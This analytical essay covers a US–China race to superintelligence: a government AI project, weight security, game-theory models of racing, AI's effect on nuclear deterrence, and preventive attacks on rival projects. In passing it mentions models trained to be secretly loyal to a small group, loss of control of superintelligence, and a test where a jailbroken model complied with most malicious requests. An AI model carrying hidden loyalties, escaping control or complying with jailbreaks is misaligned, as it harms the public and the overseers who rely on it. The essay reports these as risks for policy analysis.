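A government would help most with security. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a scale of five security levels. A developer at the highest level can withstand a top-priority operation by the best-resourced states. AI companies were generally at level two or three at the time and could not expect to reach the top levels within a few months.

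A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. It would also attract more determined spies, perhaps before its defences were ready. A government could avoid the trade-off by setting strict security standards for several companies, or by protecting them itself. Forethought concludes that a central project would do more to keep model weights from weaker states and criminals than from China, which has the skill to keep trying and would have a stronger motive to steal them.

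Government control might not keep an AI project secure. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its isolation and military guards, and an AI project would have to protect files that a thief could copy.

Even perfect security would carry a risk. Katzke and Futerman argue that China will keep pace if it can steal the project's results, and will have more reason to use force if it cannot. They see only three ways out of this dilemma. China might not realise how much superintelligence mattered, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide the project, but its power use, construction, chip orders and sudden recruitment of well-known researchers would probably reveal it. Finally, China might expect to win, but that requires a close race in which nobody has time to spare for safety.

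The dilemma weakens if a lead is worth less than its proponents think. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a one-generation lead in AI may not let a state dominate its rival, and that it might need to be many generations ahead. A rival only slightly behind could then tolerate the gap and would have time to close it.

### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

A single project would remove the pressure on American companies to release models before their American competitors do. Forethought thinks this benefit may be modest, because regulation could slow several companies at once. Competition also has some good effects, since companies examine each other's models for faults and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

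The larger claim is that a lead over China would allow more time for testing and regulation. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which doesn't propose a government project, argues that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to skip tests and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, which would restrict its Chinese competitors' access to chips and to its own models. The reasoning is still plausible, and critics of racing also think close competition is bad for safety.

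Analysts disagree about whether whoever leads the race would slow down. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes a government that treats safety as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. Forethought adds that stopping would be politically harder for a project created to beat China, even if it had a large lead.

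Aschenbrenner imagines officials considering a three-month delay when they receive a report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. They may have a lead but no longer believe they do. Officials who receive alarming and unreliable reports about a rival will tend to preserve their lead rather than use it to pause, and such reports will be most frequent when a pause is most needed.

Racing also weakens the research meant to make it safe. Much of that research consists of tests for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, and these tests help only if the developer can stop when a model fails. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that more capable models are better subjects for safety research and can do some of it themselves.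 That helps with technical faults, but much less with slow political work such as passing laws or negotiating with China.

### Power at home

The strongest objection to a central project is that it would concentrate power inside the United States. Forethought calls the overall balance very uncertain, but its best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly for this reason. Competing laboratories have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's misconduct. Without competitors, a small group could more easily seize power by keeping the best systems for itself or training them to be secretly loyal to its members.

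To limit the project's power, its designers could have it do only the basic training and safety tests, then let many companies adapt and sell the models. Congress could also restrict the project's right to lobby or to buy media companies. But these safeguards would be less reliable than competition, because a powerful project could later persuade the government to drop them, whereas it would have to outperform a competitor.

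Aschenbrenner fears private power more than government power. He thinks a company chief with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and he trusts the courts, laws and military traditions that have restrained American officials for centuries. Gibbons accepts the nuclear analogy as a warning about giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, though some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. Unless Congress designed a better system, moving superintelligence from a company to the White House would replace one person's authority with another's.

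The nuclear analogy also fails because nuclear weapons do harm when a government uses them, whereas Gibbons notes that a released AI model could do harm later, when other people use it for attacks. A state project that kept its models secret would reduce this danger, but not the danger that the state itself would misuse them.

The balance of power in Washington also matters to rival governments because it affects the commitment problem. If a handful of officials controlled the most capable AI systems, fewer people in the United States could stop them from breaking a promise of restraint.

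### How oversight can look like a weapons programme

Governments often take partial control of AI for safety or commercial reasons, but to other countries these measures can look like preparation for war. An essay in the Cairo Review describes this happening in both China and the United States in 2026. Chinese analysts, it reports, read the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit its use of a strategic technology. American analysts often conclude that China's private laboratories are effectively owned by the state.

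In the United States, the dispute over Fable 5 was about safeguards, but the Cairo Review expects Beijing to see it mainly as further evidence that American laboratories, cloud companies and spy agencies work together. Even safety tests can look like evidence of this, since the officials who run them may also belong to agencies that conduct cyber operations.

Some of these fears have a factual basis, since American defence and intelligence agencies use frontier models. When Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had set up a Gatling gun. Anthropic quotes the remark as evidence that American policy should move faster, but it is equally good evidence that a company's release can frighten a rival state.

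The evidence about China's military is similarly mixed. The Cairo Review finds no sign that Chinese laboratories are deeply involved in military work, while Anthropic reports that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Both can be true, because an army can adapt a model whose weights are public without much help from the company that made it. But an American planner who sees a DeepSeek model coordinating a PLA swarm has little reason to assume that DeepSeek wasn't involved.

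Even a purely commercial AI achievement can help shape military plans. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. According to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), the PLA took this victory, along with AI's success at poker, as proof that AI could be applied to wargaming. It has since held contests to develop AI for complex war games, and uses a platform called Mozi to train such systems. A government project with guarded sites and a military budget would be much harder to present as civilian than AlphaGo was.

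Comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons make this worse. If Beijing already assumes that American companies and officials work closely together, it will take such a comparison by a chief executive as a hint of official intentions. The Cairo Review argues that these comparisons can become self-fulfilling by pushing both governments towards treating AI as a weapon. Analysts' published opinions are only a rough guide to what Xi Jinping and his senior advisers believe. Still, this evidence shows that a government cannot count on its rival to notice the difference between supervising laboratories and using them for military purposes.

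### What China wants, and how far behind it is

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, an assumption behind much of the case for an American project. China does not talk or behave in public as though it were trying to get there first, and neither country has adopted the secrecy of the early nuclear arms race. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of a Chinese race almost entirely to people and organisations linked to the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from it.

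China's published plans emphasize spreading AI through the economy, under the "AI Plus" policy, and making the technology "self-reliant and controllable", which does not require state ownership. But some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion. Chinese military strategists also hope that AI will help the PLA catch up with American forces and eventually surpass them. All this is consistent with China wanting to be a leading AI power without having committed itself to a single race. China could still change its mind, especially in response to an American government project.

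China would enter such a race with far less computing power than the United States, since it had about a fifth of the American total in 2025. In May 2026, Anthropic cited an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would produce 4 percent as much total processing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Another estimate is that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls. Washington has sometimes loosened them instead, for instance by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

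The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller. In May Anthropic estimated that the best American systems were at least several months ahead, and in August Schneier and Sanders still described Chinese and open-source competitors as only a few months behind. Chinese laboratories have stayed close through talent, loopholes in the export controls, and distillation (training a model on a better model's answers). Anthropic thinks closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could give American systems a lead of 12 to 24 months.

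A secret government project might lengthen the American lead in a way that pooling chips alone would not. If the project kept its best model off the market, nobody could distil it. China would then lose both a means of catching up and one of its main sources of information about what American AI can do.

### Why rivals may race even when both fear the result

A state can join a race it does not want. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States estimates that it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would be as bad for the United States as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would then build, but it would hold back if it put the chance of China building superintelligence at 5 percent.

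Game theorists distinguish two versions of this problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the first with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1 to allow for its dangers. Racing is still the best choice, since 1 is more than 0 and 4 is more than 3. The problem becomes a trust dilemma only if racing alone is worth less than 3. Katzke and Futerman argue that it is, because a state that raced alone could still face an attack, lose control of its system or lose its democracy.

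*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, first modelled the problem formally, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, summarises and extends that model. In the 2016 model, each developer chooses how many safety precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. Suppose one developer has an ability of 10 and another 9, and full precautions subtract 2 points. With full precautions, the leader would drop to 8 and lose to a rival that took none. If the rival's ability were only 6, the leader could take every precaution and still win. Developers are therefore most tempted to cut corners when their abilities are close. Knowing too much about a rival can also be dangerous, because a leader may drop its precautions if it learns that the rival is right behind.

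Roussel and colleagues replace the range of safety levels with a choice between racing and pausing, which governments might actually face. Pausing removes the risk of catastrophe from a state's own project, while racing carries a 15 percent risk, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and measure the harm of a catastrophe, C, against it, so C = 5 means a catastrophe would be five times as bad as a safe win would be good.

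A simplified example shows where their cost thresholds come from. Take two equally capable states in a contest where the loser gets nothing. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, suppose that it wins 80 percent of the time. The average payoffs to the first state are then:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.12C |
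| It races | 0.68 − 0.12C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

Pausing is the better choice when C is above 1.5 if the rival pauses, but only when C is above 7.5 if the rival races. Below 1.5, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Preemption. Above 7.5, both pause without needing to trust each other (Safe Harmony). Between the two values, each state does what it expects the other to do (Trust).

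Unequal states can also end up in a fourth world, Subversion, in which the leader pauses out of fear of catastrophe and the weaker state races in the hope of overtaking it. A smaller prize for the winner lowers the thresholds and makes a pause easier to sustain. So does moderate uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, because neither side can then be sure a sprint would succeed. These results depend on how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be, and nobody knows what value officials in Washington or Beijing assign to C. The authors think this value is rising, but much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls.

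### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker result. He compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which one state is considering a disarming attack. Let p be the chance that the attack destroys the rival's weapons, V the value of succeeding, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of striking. Waiting keeps the peace and is worth zero. A strike therefore pays only if pV − (1 − p)D − I is above zero, which means that V must exceed

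V* = (I + (1 − p)D) / p.

With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize must be worth more than 910 if the chance of disarming the rival is 10 percent, but just over 12 is enough if the chance is 90 percent. More destructive retaliation raises the threshold, which is how nuclear deterrence works.

In the AI race, p becomes the chance that the system stays under control, and D the damage if it does not. A state that deploys first again gets pV − (1 − p)D − I on average. But its rival now suffers the disaster too, so the state that waits gets −(1 − p)D. The expected damage is the same for both and cancels out, so deploying first is better than waiting whenever V is above I/p.

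With p = 0.5 and I = 1, that threshold is V = 2, regardless of D, the loss from a disaster. But if D is 100, deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 102. Between 2 and 102, a state deploys even though it expects to lose, because it expects to lose more by letting its rival go first. At V = 50, for example, it expects to lose 26 by deploying and 50 by following. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse disaster makes the region larger. If D rises to 1,000, the upper end rises to 1,002 while the lower end stays at 2.

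The algebra is correct, but the result depends on Tan's assumptions about waiting. He assumes that the rival is certain to deploy if the first state does not, and is just as likely to lose control. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, the value of waiting would be zero, as in the nuclear case, and the threshold would rise back to 102. Tan acknowledges that his model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. He contrasts it with a 2025 RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which states choose before the race starts and mutual restraint can last if the risk is large enough.

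The race-or-pause example works the same way. If a state that paused had no chance of beating a rival that raced, C would not affect the comparison between racing and pausing when the rival raced, but it would still matter when the rival paused.

Another assumption is that the winner takes everything. If the loser received 40 percent of the value, the lower threshold in the example would rise from 2 to 10. The suicide region would disappear only if the loser's share reached about 49.5 percent. A government might find it hard to promise its main rival that much, and even harder to make the promise credible.

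A state that considers itself more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium", equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two states' chances of keeping control. If a government puts its own chance at 60 percent and its rival's at 50, and D is 100, the premium is 10. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the government would deploy even if it placed no value on the system itself. Such beliefs can rest on weak evidence. Anthropic reports a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. That difference in resistance to misuse is large, but it is little help in predicting which country would lose control of a superintelligence.

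A government project would change several of these conditions at once. It might widen the gap between the two countries, which would make it easier for the leader to take precautions. It would also convince China that the race is for military power and that the United States intends to win, making China more likely to treat an American race as certain. A government can order a pause that no single company would risk, but it can do that through regulation without owning or merging the laboratories. In the world of Trust, a pause also has to be visible to the other side, and the secrecy that protects a project's weights would make it harder for China to tell whether the project had stopped.

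## Whether advanced AI could weaken nuclear deterrence

The value of a lead in AI depends heavily on whether AI can defeat nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate terms on the matters Russia cares about most, because Russia could respond with nuclear weapons. The same threat would limit what a state could gain from a large lead in AI. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that a decisive military advantage would require a leap in capability that is too sudden for other states to keep up with and that undermines their nuclear deterrents.

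In an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*, described three ways a state could escape nuclear retaliation. It could destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival launched them, disable the systems that carry the order to fire, or intercept the missiles that survived. An attacker would probably try all three at once.

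### The arithmetic of retaliation

Suppose a country has 100 warheads to retaliate with. The attacker has an 80 percent chance of destroying each one before launch and a 75 percent chance of intercepting each one that is launched, so it has a 95 percent chance of stopping any given warhead. On average, five arrive. If the warheads' fates are independent, the chance that none arrives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all 100, the attacker would need about a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each one.

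Independence means that missing one warhead does not make the attacker more likely to miss another. In practice, misses would tend to occur together because warheads share submarines and the attacker's sensors share software. If the country's 100 warheads are split evenly among ten submarines, and the attacker has a 0.95 probability of destroying each submarine, five warheads still survive on average, but the chance that none survive rises to about 60 percent. In the extreme case, if a new decoy has a 5 percent chance of fooling the whole system, the attacker has a 95 percent chance of complete success and a 5 percent chance of facing all 100 warheads. With independent failures, the attacker would almost never face more than 20.

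Tan's formula for a nuclear standoff shows roughly how much this matters. The last column again uses a cost of 1 for striking and damage of 100 from any retaliation.

| How failures occur | Average number arriving | Chance that none arrives | Prize needed to justify an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each warhead separately | 5 | 0.6% | about 17,000 |
| Each submarine separately, ten warheads on each | 5 | 60% | about 69 |
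| All warheads together | 5 | 95% | about 6 |

The formula is crude because it treats five warheads and 100 as equally bad. But it shows that a leader told that a system is "95 percent effective" still doesn't know whether an attack would be madness or a reasonable gamble. The answer depends on how correlated the system's failures are, which nobody could find out without starting a nuclear war.

Strategists also disagree about the value of a first strike that reduces an enemy's 100 warheads to five. Many academics hold that any attack is suicidal if it leaves some warheads able to hit cities, so partial success has little value. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing 20 cities is much worse than losing two. AI could make a first strike more tempting to governments that hold this view long before it made one safe.

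### Finding submarines

Winter-Levy says that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one would gain little. Submarines are also the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic radiation, including radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, which are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Only low-frequency sound travels far, the ocean distorts it, and growing merchant ship traffic adds to the background noise.

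AI could pick faint signals out of this noise. It could also combine sonar with measurements of the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull and satellite radar images of surface wakes. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes a large constellation of radar satellites, and other satellites that scan the sea with pulses of light and could detect submarines down to 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines that the satellites found. But wakes are visible only in certain conditions, the light pulses need clear weather, and today's drones have little endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing their position.

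A study in *International Security*, summarised by the Belfer Center, examined the technologies that might make the oceans "transparent". It found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, can improve detection, and only incrementally. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that a navy can use the same sensors to protect its submarines from whatever is hunting them. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay near home, where this is easier. Navies can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. If the oceans did become transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

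States do not always adapt in time. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, so the US Navy was quite good at tracking them between the 1960s and the 1980s, but it never came close to being able to destroy them all at once.

Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years, but such forecasts depend on how fast science advances. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. A century of ordinary progress would then take a decade, ending before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on the first submarine began in 2020 and should end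 in 2031, and that the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. At ten times the speed, 20 years of progress in sensing would take two. Research on countermeasures might speed up as well, but a navy cannot replace its submarines in two years.

### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. Crews hide them under netting, under bridges and in tunnels, and move them at night or under cloud. An attacker that knows where a launcher is can easily destroy it, so the launcher's survival depends on how recently the attacker located it. A launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 80 square kilometres five minutes after its last sighting, and about 2,800 square kilometres after half an hour. Most unclassified models assume that the attacker bombards the whole search area with nuclear warheads, so a smaller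 area requires far fewer of them.

AI already does this kind of work well. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and pictures from China's military parades can be used to train a recognition system. Radar satellites would also remove much of the protection that darkness and cloud provide.

The cheapest defences need no advanced technology. A state can cover its roads with netting or build dummy launchers, which give the attacker more targets and make it less sure that each one is real. Doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could have reached since it was last seen, though it also makes accidents more likely. In a crisis, the state could attack the satellites tracking its launchers. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, has argued that AI could also help the defender by designing better deceptions. Mobile launchers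 still look considerably more vulnerable than submarines.

### Disabling nuclear command

Missile silos do not move, so an attacker's main problem in destroying them is time. The defender may launch on warning, which means firing its missiles as soon as its sensors detect an attack, before any warhead lands. Pimpale calculates that missiles fired from submarines on low trajectories could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. If the attacker could also confuse or delay the defender's command system for those ten minutes, the defender might never launch many of its silo-based missiles.

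The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites that detect the heat of a launch, ground radars and flying command posts. AI might help to track those aircraft, but it adds little against a bunker 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct nuclear hit. The danger from cyberattack is greater and much harder to judge. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to gain outright control of a rival's warning system, but cites the software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos found as a sign that AI could help to slow such a system or make its operators doubt it.

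In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that states can isolate their nuclear command systems more thoroughly from outside networks and protect radio orders with printed tables of random codes. An attacker would also need long-term access to the network, and discovery of the intrusion could look like the start of a war. The attacker could test its malware only on a model of the target, built from whatever its spies had learned.

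Stopping a government from giving orders might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to fire. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack killed its leaders.

### Intercepting what survives

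A land-based missile travels at roughly 20 times the speed of sound and takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, a defence must detect the launch, predict the missile's path, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering a missile defence system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

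AI could improve missile defence by helping to predict missiles' paths, recognise decoys and design lighter interceptors. But it would have to learn what decoys look like from the rival's missile tests, and the rival could stage misleading ones. A state can also fire more missiles than the defence can intercept, or use hypersonic missiles, which change course in flight. Fearon adds that even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities.

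Missiles have usually cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. If a country with a lead in AI could build interceptors for $100,000, its rival would go bankrupt trying to overwhelm them. Pimpale expects AI to automate most of the engineering and paperwork in military production by the mid-2030s, making tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit affordable.

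The size of the saving is doubtful. Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut costs tenfold, but the example needs a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Pimpale also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 31 to 51 percent of their budgets on making and launching the product. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. To reach a tenth, the cost of making and launching would also have to drop by about 70 to 80 percent. That may be possible for some parts. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand. Rockets and propellant offer less room for savings.

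### Is a decisive advantage attainable?

The best-known arguments that AI could overcome these obstacles come from Leopold Aschenbrenner and from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. In passages quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of months could be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents", and Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that a state with a monopoly on such AI could reshape world affairs on its own terms. Aschenbrenner imagines sensors that find every nuclear weapon and billions of tiny drones that disable them. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI takes the idea seriously but leaves the question open, because arsenals might prove quite resistant. The drones would have to reach submerged submarines and missiles in sealed silos within a few minutes.

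Fearon thinks that such arguments give AI whatever abilities they need to work. If it could control people's minds, no defence would work, and nuclear weapons would not be the main concern. He therefore starts from what even superintelligence could not do. It could not predict which route a general will choose by tossing a coin in private, or turn a brilliant design into a working weapon without factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Most importantly, it could not reliably estimate an attack's chance of success when the attack depends on thousands of uncertain steps and cannot be rehearsed. Geist goes further and argues that combining all the sensor data may be computationally impossible for any machine. Winter-Levy is sceptical about a disarming strike but isn't sure he would go that far.

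Fearon also doubts that wealth or better conventional weapons could substitute for a disarming strike. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker side can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output and still cannot make it give up its nuclear weapons.

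Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, report a similar conclusion from a forthcoming manuscript by Coates. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, a state would need to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation below the level it would consider disastrous. That requires a set of demanding technical conditions, which Coates thinks are unlikely to hold even if only one country had powerful AI.

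Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND list a broader set of hard national security problems from AGI: sudden "wonder weapons", a shift in the global balance of power, weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts, AI systems that act on their own, and greater strategic instability. Fearon considers wonder weapons and a power shift too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or a pre-emptive attack. He worries more about terrorists with AI-designed pathogens and concedes that instability deserves some attention.

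Much of this disagreement is about speed. The sceptics expect rivals to counter each advance, as they usually did in the Cold War. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could turn into military power faster than rivals could adapt, which would open a "window of vulnerability". They expect armies and bureaucracies to slow even a sudden breakthrough, but nobody knows by how much. A leader would also have to be willing to use the advantage, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons.

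On present evidence, a state is unlikely to become confident that it could escape all retaliation. A partial gain, which would be enough to make a rival afraid, is much more plausible because AI can already help find trucks and break into computer networks.

### Mistaken beliefs and secret projects

A government decides whether to strike or put its forces on alert based on what it believes. In Ellsberg's model, a state that wrongly thinks its missiles are vulnerable has the same low threshold for striking first as a state whose missiles really are vulnerable. Karl Mueller argues more generally in the RAND collection that leaders' expectations about AI matter more for deterrence than how fast AI actually progresses.

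The Center for Global Security Research's *2025 Net Assessment Workshop Summary* (2026) reports that Russia and China still appear to think they are vulnerable to an American first strike, despite more than a decade of modernising and expanding their nuclear forces. AI gives them a new reason to think so, and one that is hard to check. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about which of them is ahead.

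A state that fears losing its ability to retaliate can try to protect it by building more warheads, launching on warning, letting lower-ranking officers fire, or automating part of the launch decision, but these measures make an accident more likely. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026, so no treaty now prevents either country from building up its arsenal in response to a danger that may not exist. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* found that the Trump administration had since failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons.

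An attacker may also be confident in a wrong estimate of its chance of success if its AI has learned to mistake decoys for launchers or has missed a submarine in every simulation. A government that believed it had a 60 percent chance of disarming its rival, when the true figure was 0.6 percent, would discover the error only when its rival retaliated.

Some breakthroughs are easier for a rival to detect than others. Thousands of interceptors in orbit or sensors across an ocean are visible and take years to build, which leaves time to respond. Software that finds submarines in data a government already holds would be invisible to outsiders. A state AI project is particularly well placed to develop such software because it can combine the most capable models with secret sonar recordings and satellite images, while a private company usually has the models but not the data.

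Pruet and colleagues point out that science used to need many people and large investments, which gave other countries some idea of the research under way. An AI system might make a militarily important discovery inside a data centre that nobody outside can observe. They also argue that a government is less likely to attack first if it believes it has time to respond to a rival's advance. Secrecy takes away much of that confidence. A government that had learned to track its rival's submarines would keep quiet so that the rival did not change its tactics. Since a government that had learned nothing might also keep quiet, the rival could not tell from silence whether its submarines were still hidden.

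Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is more dangerous than AGI's arrival, and that a faster and more transparent race might therefore be safer. A secret government project could speed up the race without making it more transparent. Pimpale warns that a lagging state could close the gap by disrupting its rival's AI development, but only if it acted early. A state that cannot see its rival's progress may decide that waiting is too risky.

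## Sabotage and preventive attack on a rival's AI project

A government that fears a rival's AI project can try to stop it rather than outcompete it. An attack for this purpose would usually be preventive, meaning that it aims to keep the rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack aims to disrupt an enemy attack that is under way or about to begin. Pre-emption is much easier to justify because the enemy has already chosen war, whereas a state training an AI model may never use it against anyone.

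### A worked example

A simplified version of Robert Powell's model of the commitment problem shows when a preventive attack is worthwhile. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth ten units. One unit is available today, and the other nine come later, after one of the states has grown much stronger. The declining state has an even chance of winning a war today. The winner takes all ten units, and each side loses c units by fighting, so attacking now is worth 5 − c to the declining state on average.

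If the declining state waits, it can get at most the one available unit today. Later, its rival needs to give it only as much as it could gain by fighting. This amount is 9q − c, or zero if that is negative, where q is the declining state's reduced chance of victory. The declining state therefore attacks today if 5 − c is greater than 1 plus whatever it can expect later, which is true exactly when c is below 4 and q is below 4/9, or about 0.44.

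If c = 2 and q = 0.3, attacking is worth 3 to the declining state and waiting is worth 1.7, so it attacks. The war is wasteful, because the rising state could prevent it by giving up today's unit and two of the later nine. The rising state would keep seven units, whereas war is worth only 3 to it. But once it is stronger, it will need to hand over only 0.7, and nothing can force it to keep a promise to give more.

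The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If five of the ten units were available before the balance of power shifted, the rising state could hand them all to its rival at once. Waiting would then be worth at least five units to the rival, which is better than any costly war. An AI lead that grew over many years would leave time for this bargain, but a sudden jump would not.

Between nuclear powers, the losses from a general war (c) include the possible destruction of cities, so they would far exceed four-tenths of the value of almost any prize. The model implies that a nuclear-armed state should not start such a war to stop a rival's rise. It also understates what a declining nuclear power could keep by waiting, since that state could still threaten a ruinous war over what it cared about most, as James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

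An attack could still look worthwhile in two cases. Leaders might believe that a rival's superintelligence would destroy their country, in which case the prize is national survival and even a terrible war may seem the lesser harm. Or they might expect a limited attack to stay limited. Suppose that a raid on a data centre offers the same even chance of securing the prize, brings a loss of 0.5 in itself, and carries some chance of a nuclear war that would bring a loss of 100. If that chance is 2 percent, the expected loss is 2.5 and the raid can be worthwhile. If it is 5 percent, the expected loss is 5.5 and the raid is never worthwhile. No government can estimate the risk of escalation precisely enough to tell 2 percent from 5 percent.

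### When states choose preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash developed a broader framework in the working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which became the RAND report *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025) quotes its four main variables in *Import AI 430*. The first three correspond roughly to the numbers in the example: how the balance of power is likely to shift, how well an attack would work, and what the attacker would lose by it. The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, where conflict includes the rival making excessive demands without going to war. A government that expected a stronger rival to leave it alone would have little reason to attack, which is why Patell and Guest suggest that a leading state might lower the risk by showing restraint.

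According to the report, preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up. Clark concludes that explaining the potential of advanced AI to political leaders may therefore make them more willing to use force against it.

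Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely, but they find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The worked example suggests a reason. A state that already had AGI might have an 80 percent chance of winning a war instead of 50 percent. It would then be willing to attack at any cost below 7, not just below 4, provided that its later chance of winning would be less than about 78 percent. It would also know from experience what the technology could do, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act on a forecast. The RAND finding is at least as much a reason to worry that an American government with a successful project might attack a Chinese one as that China might attack an American project that is about to succeed. Much of the debate focuses on the second case.

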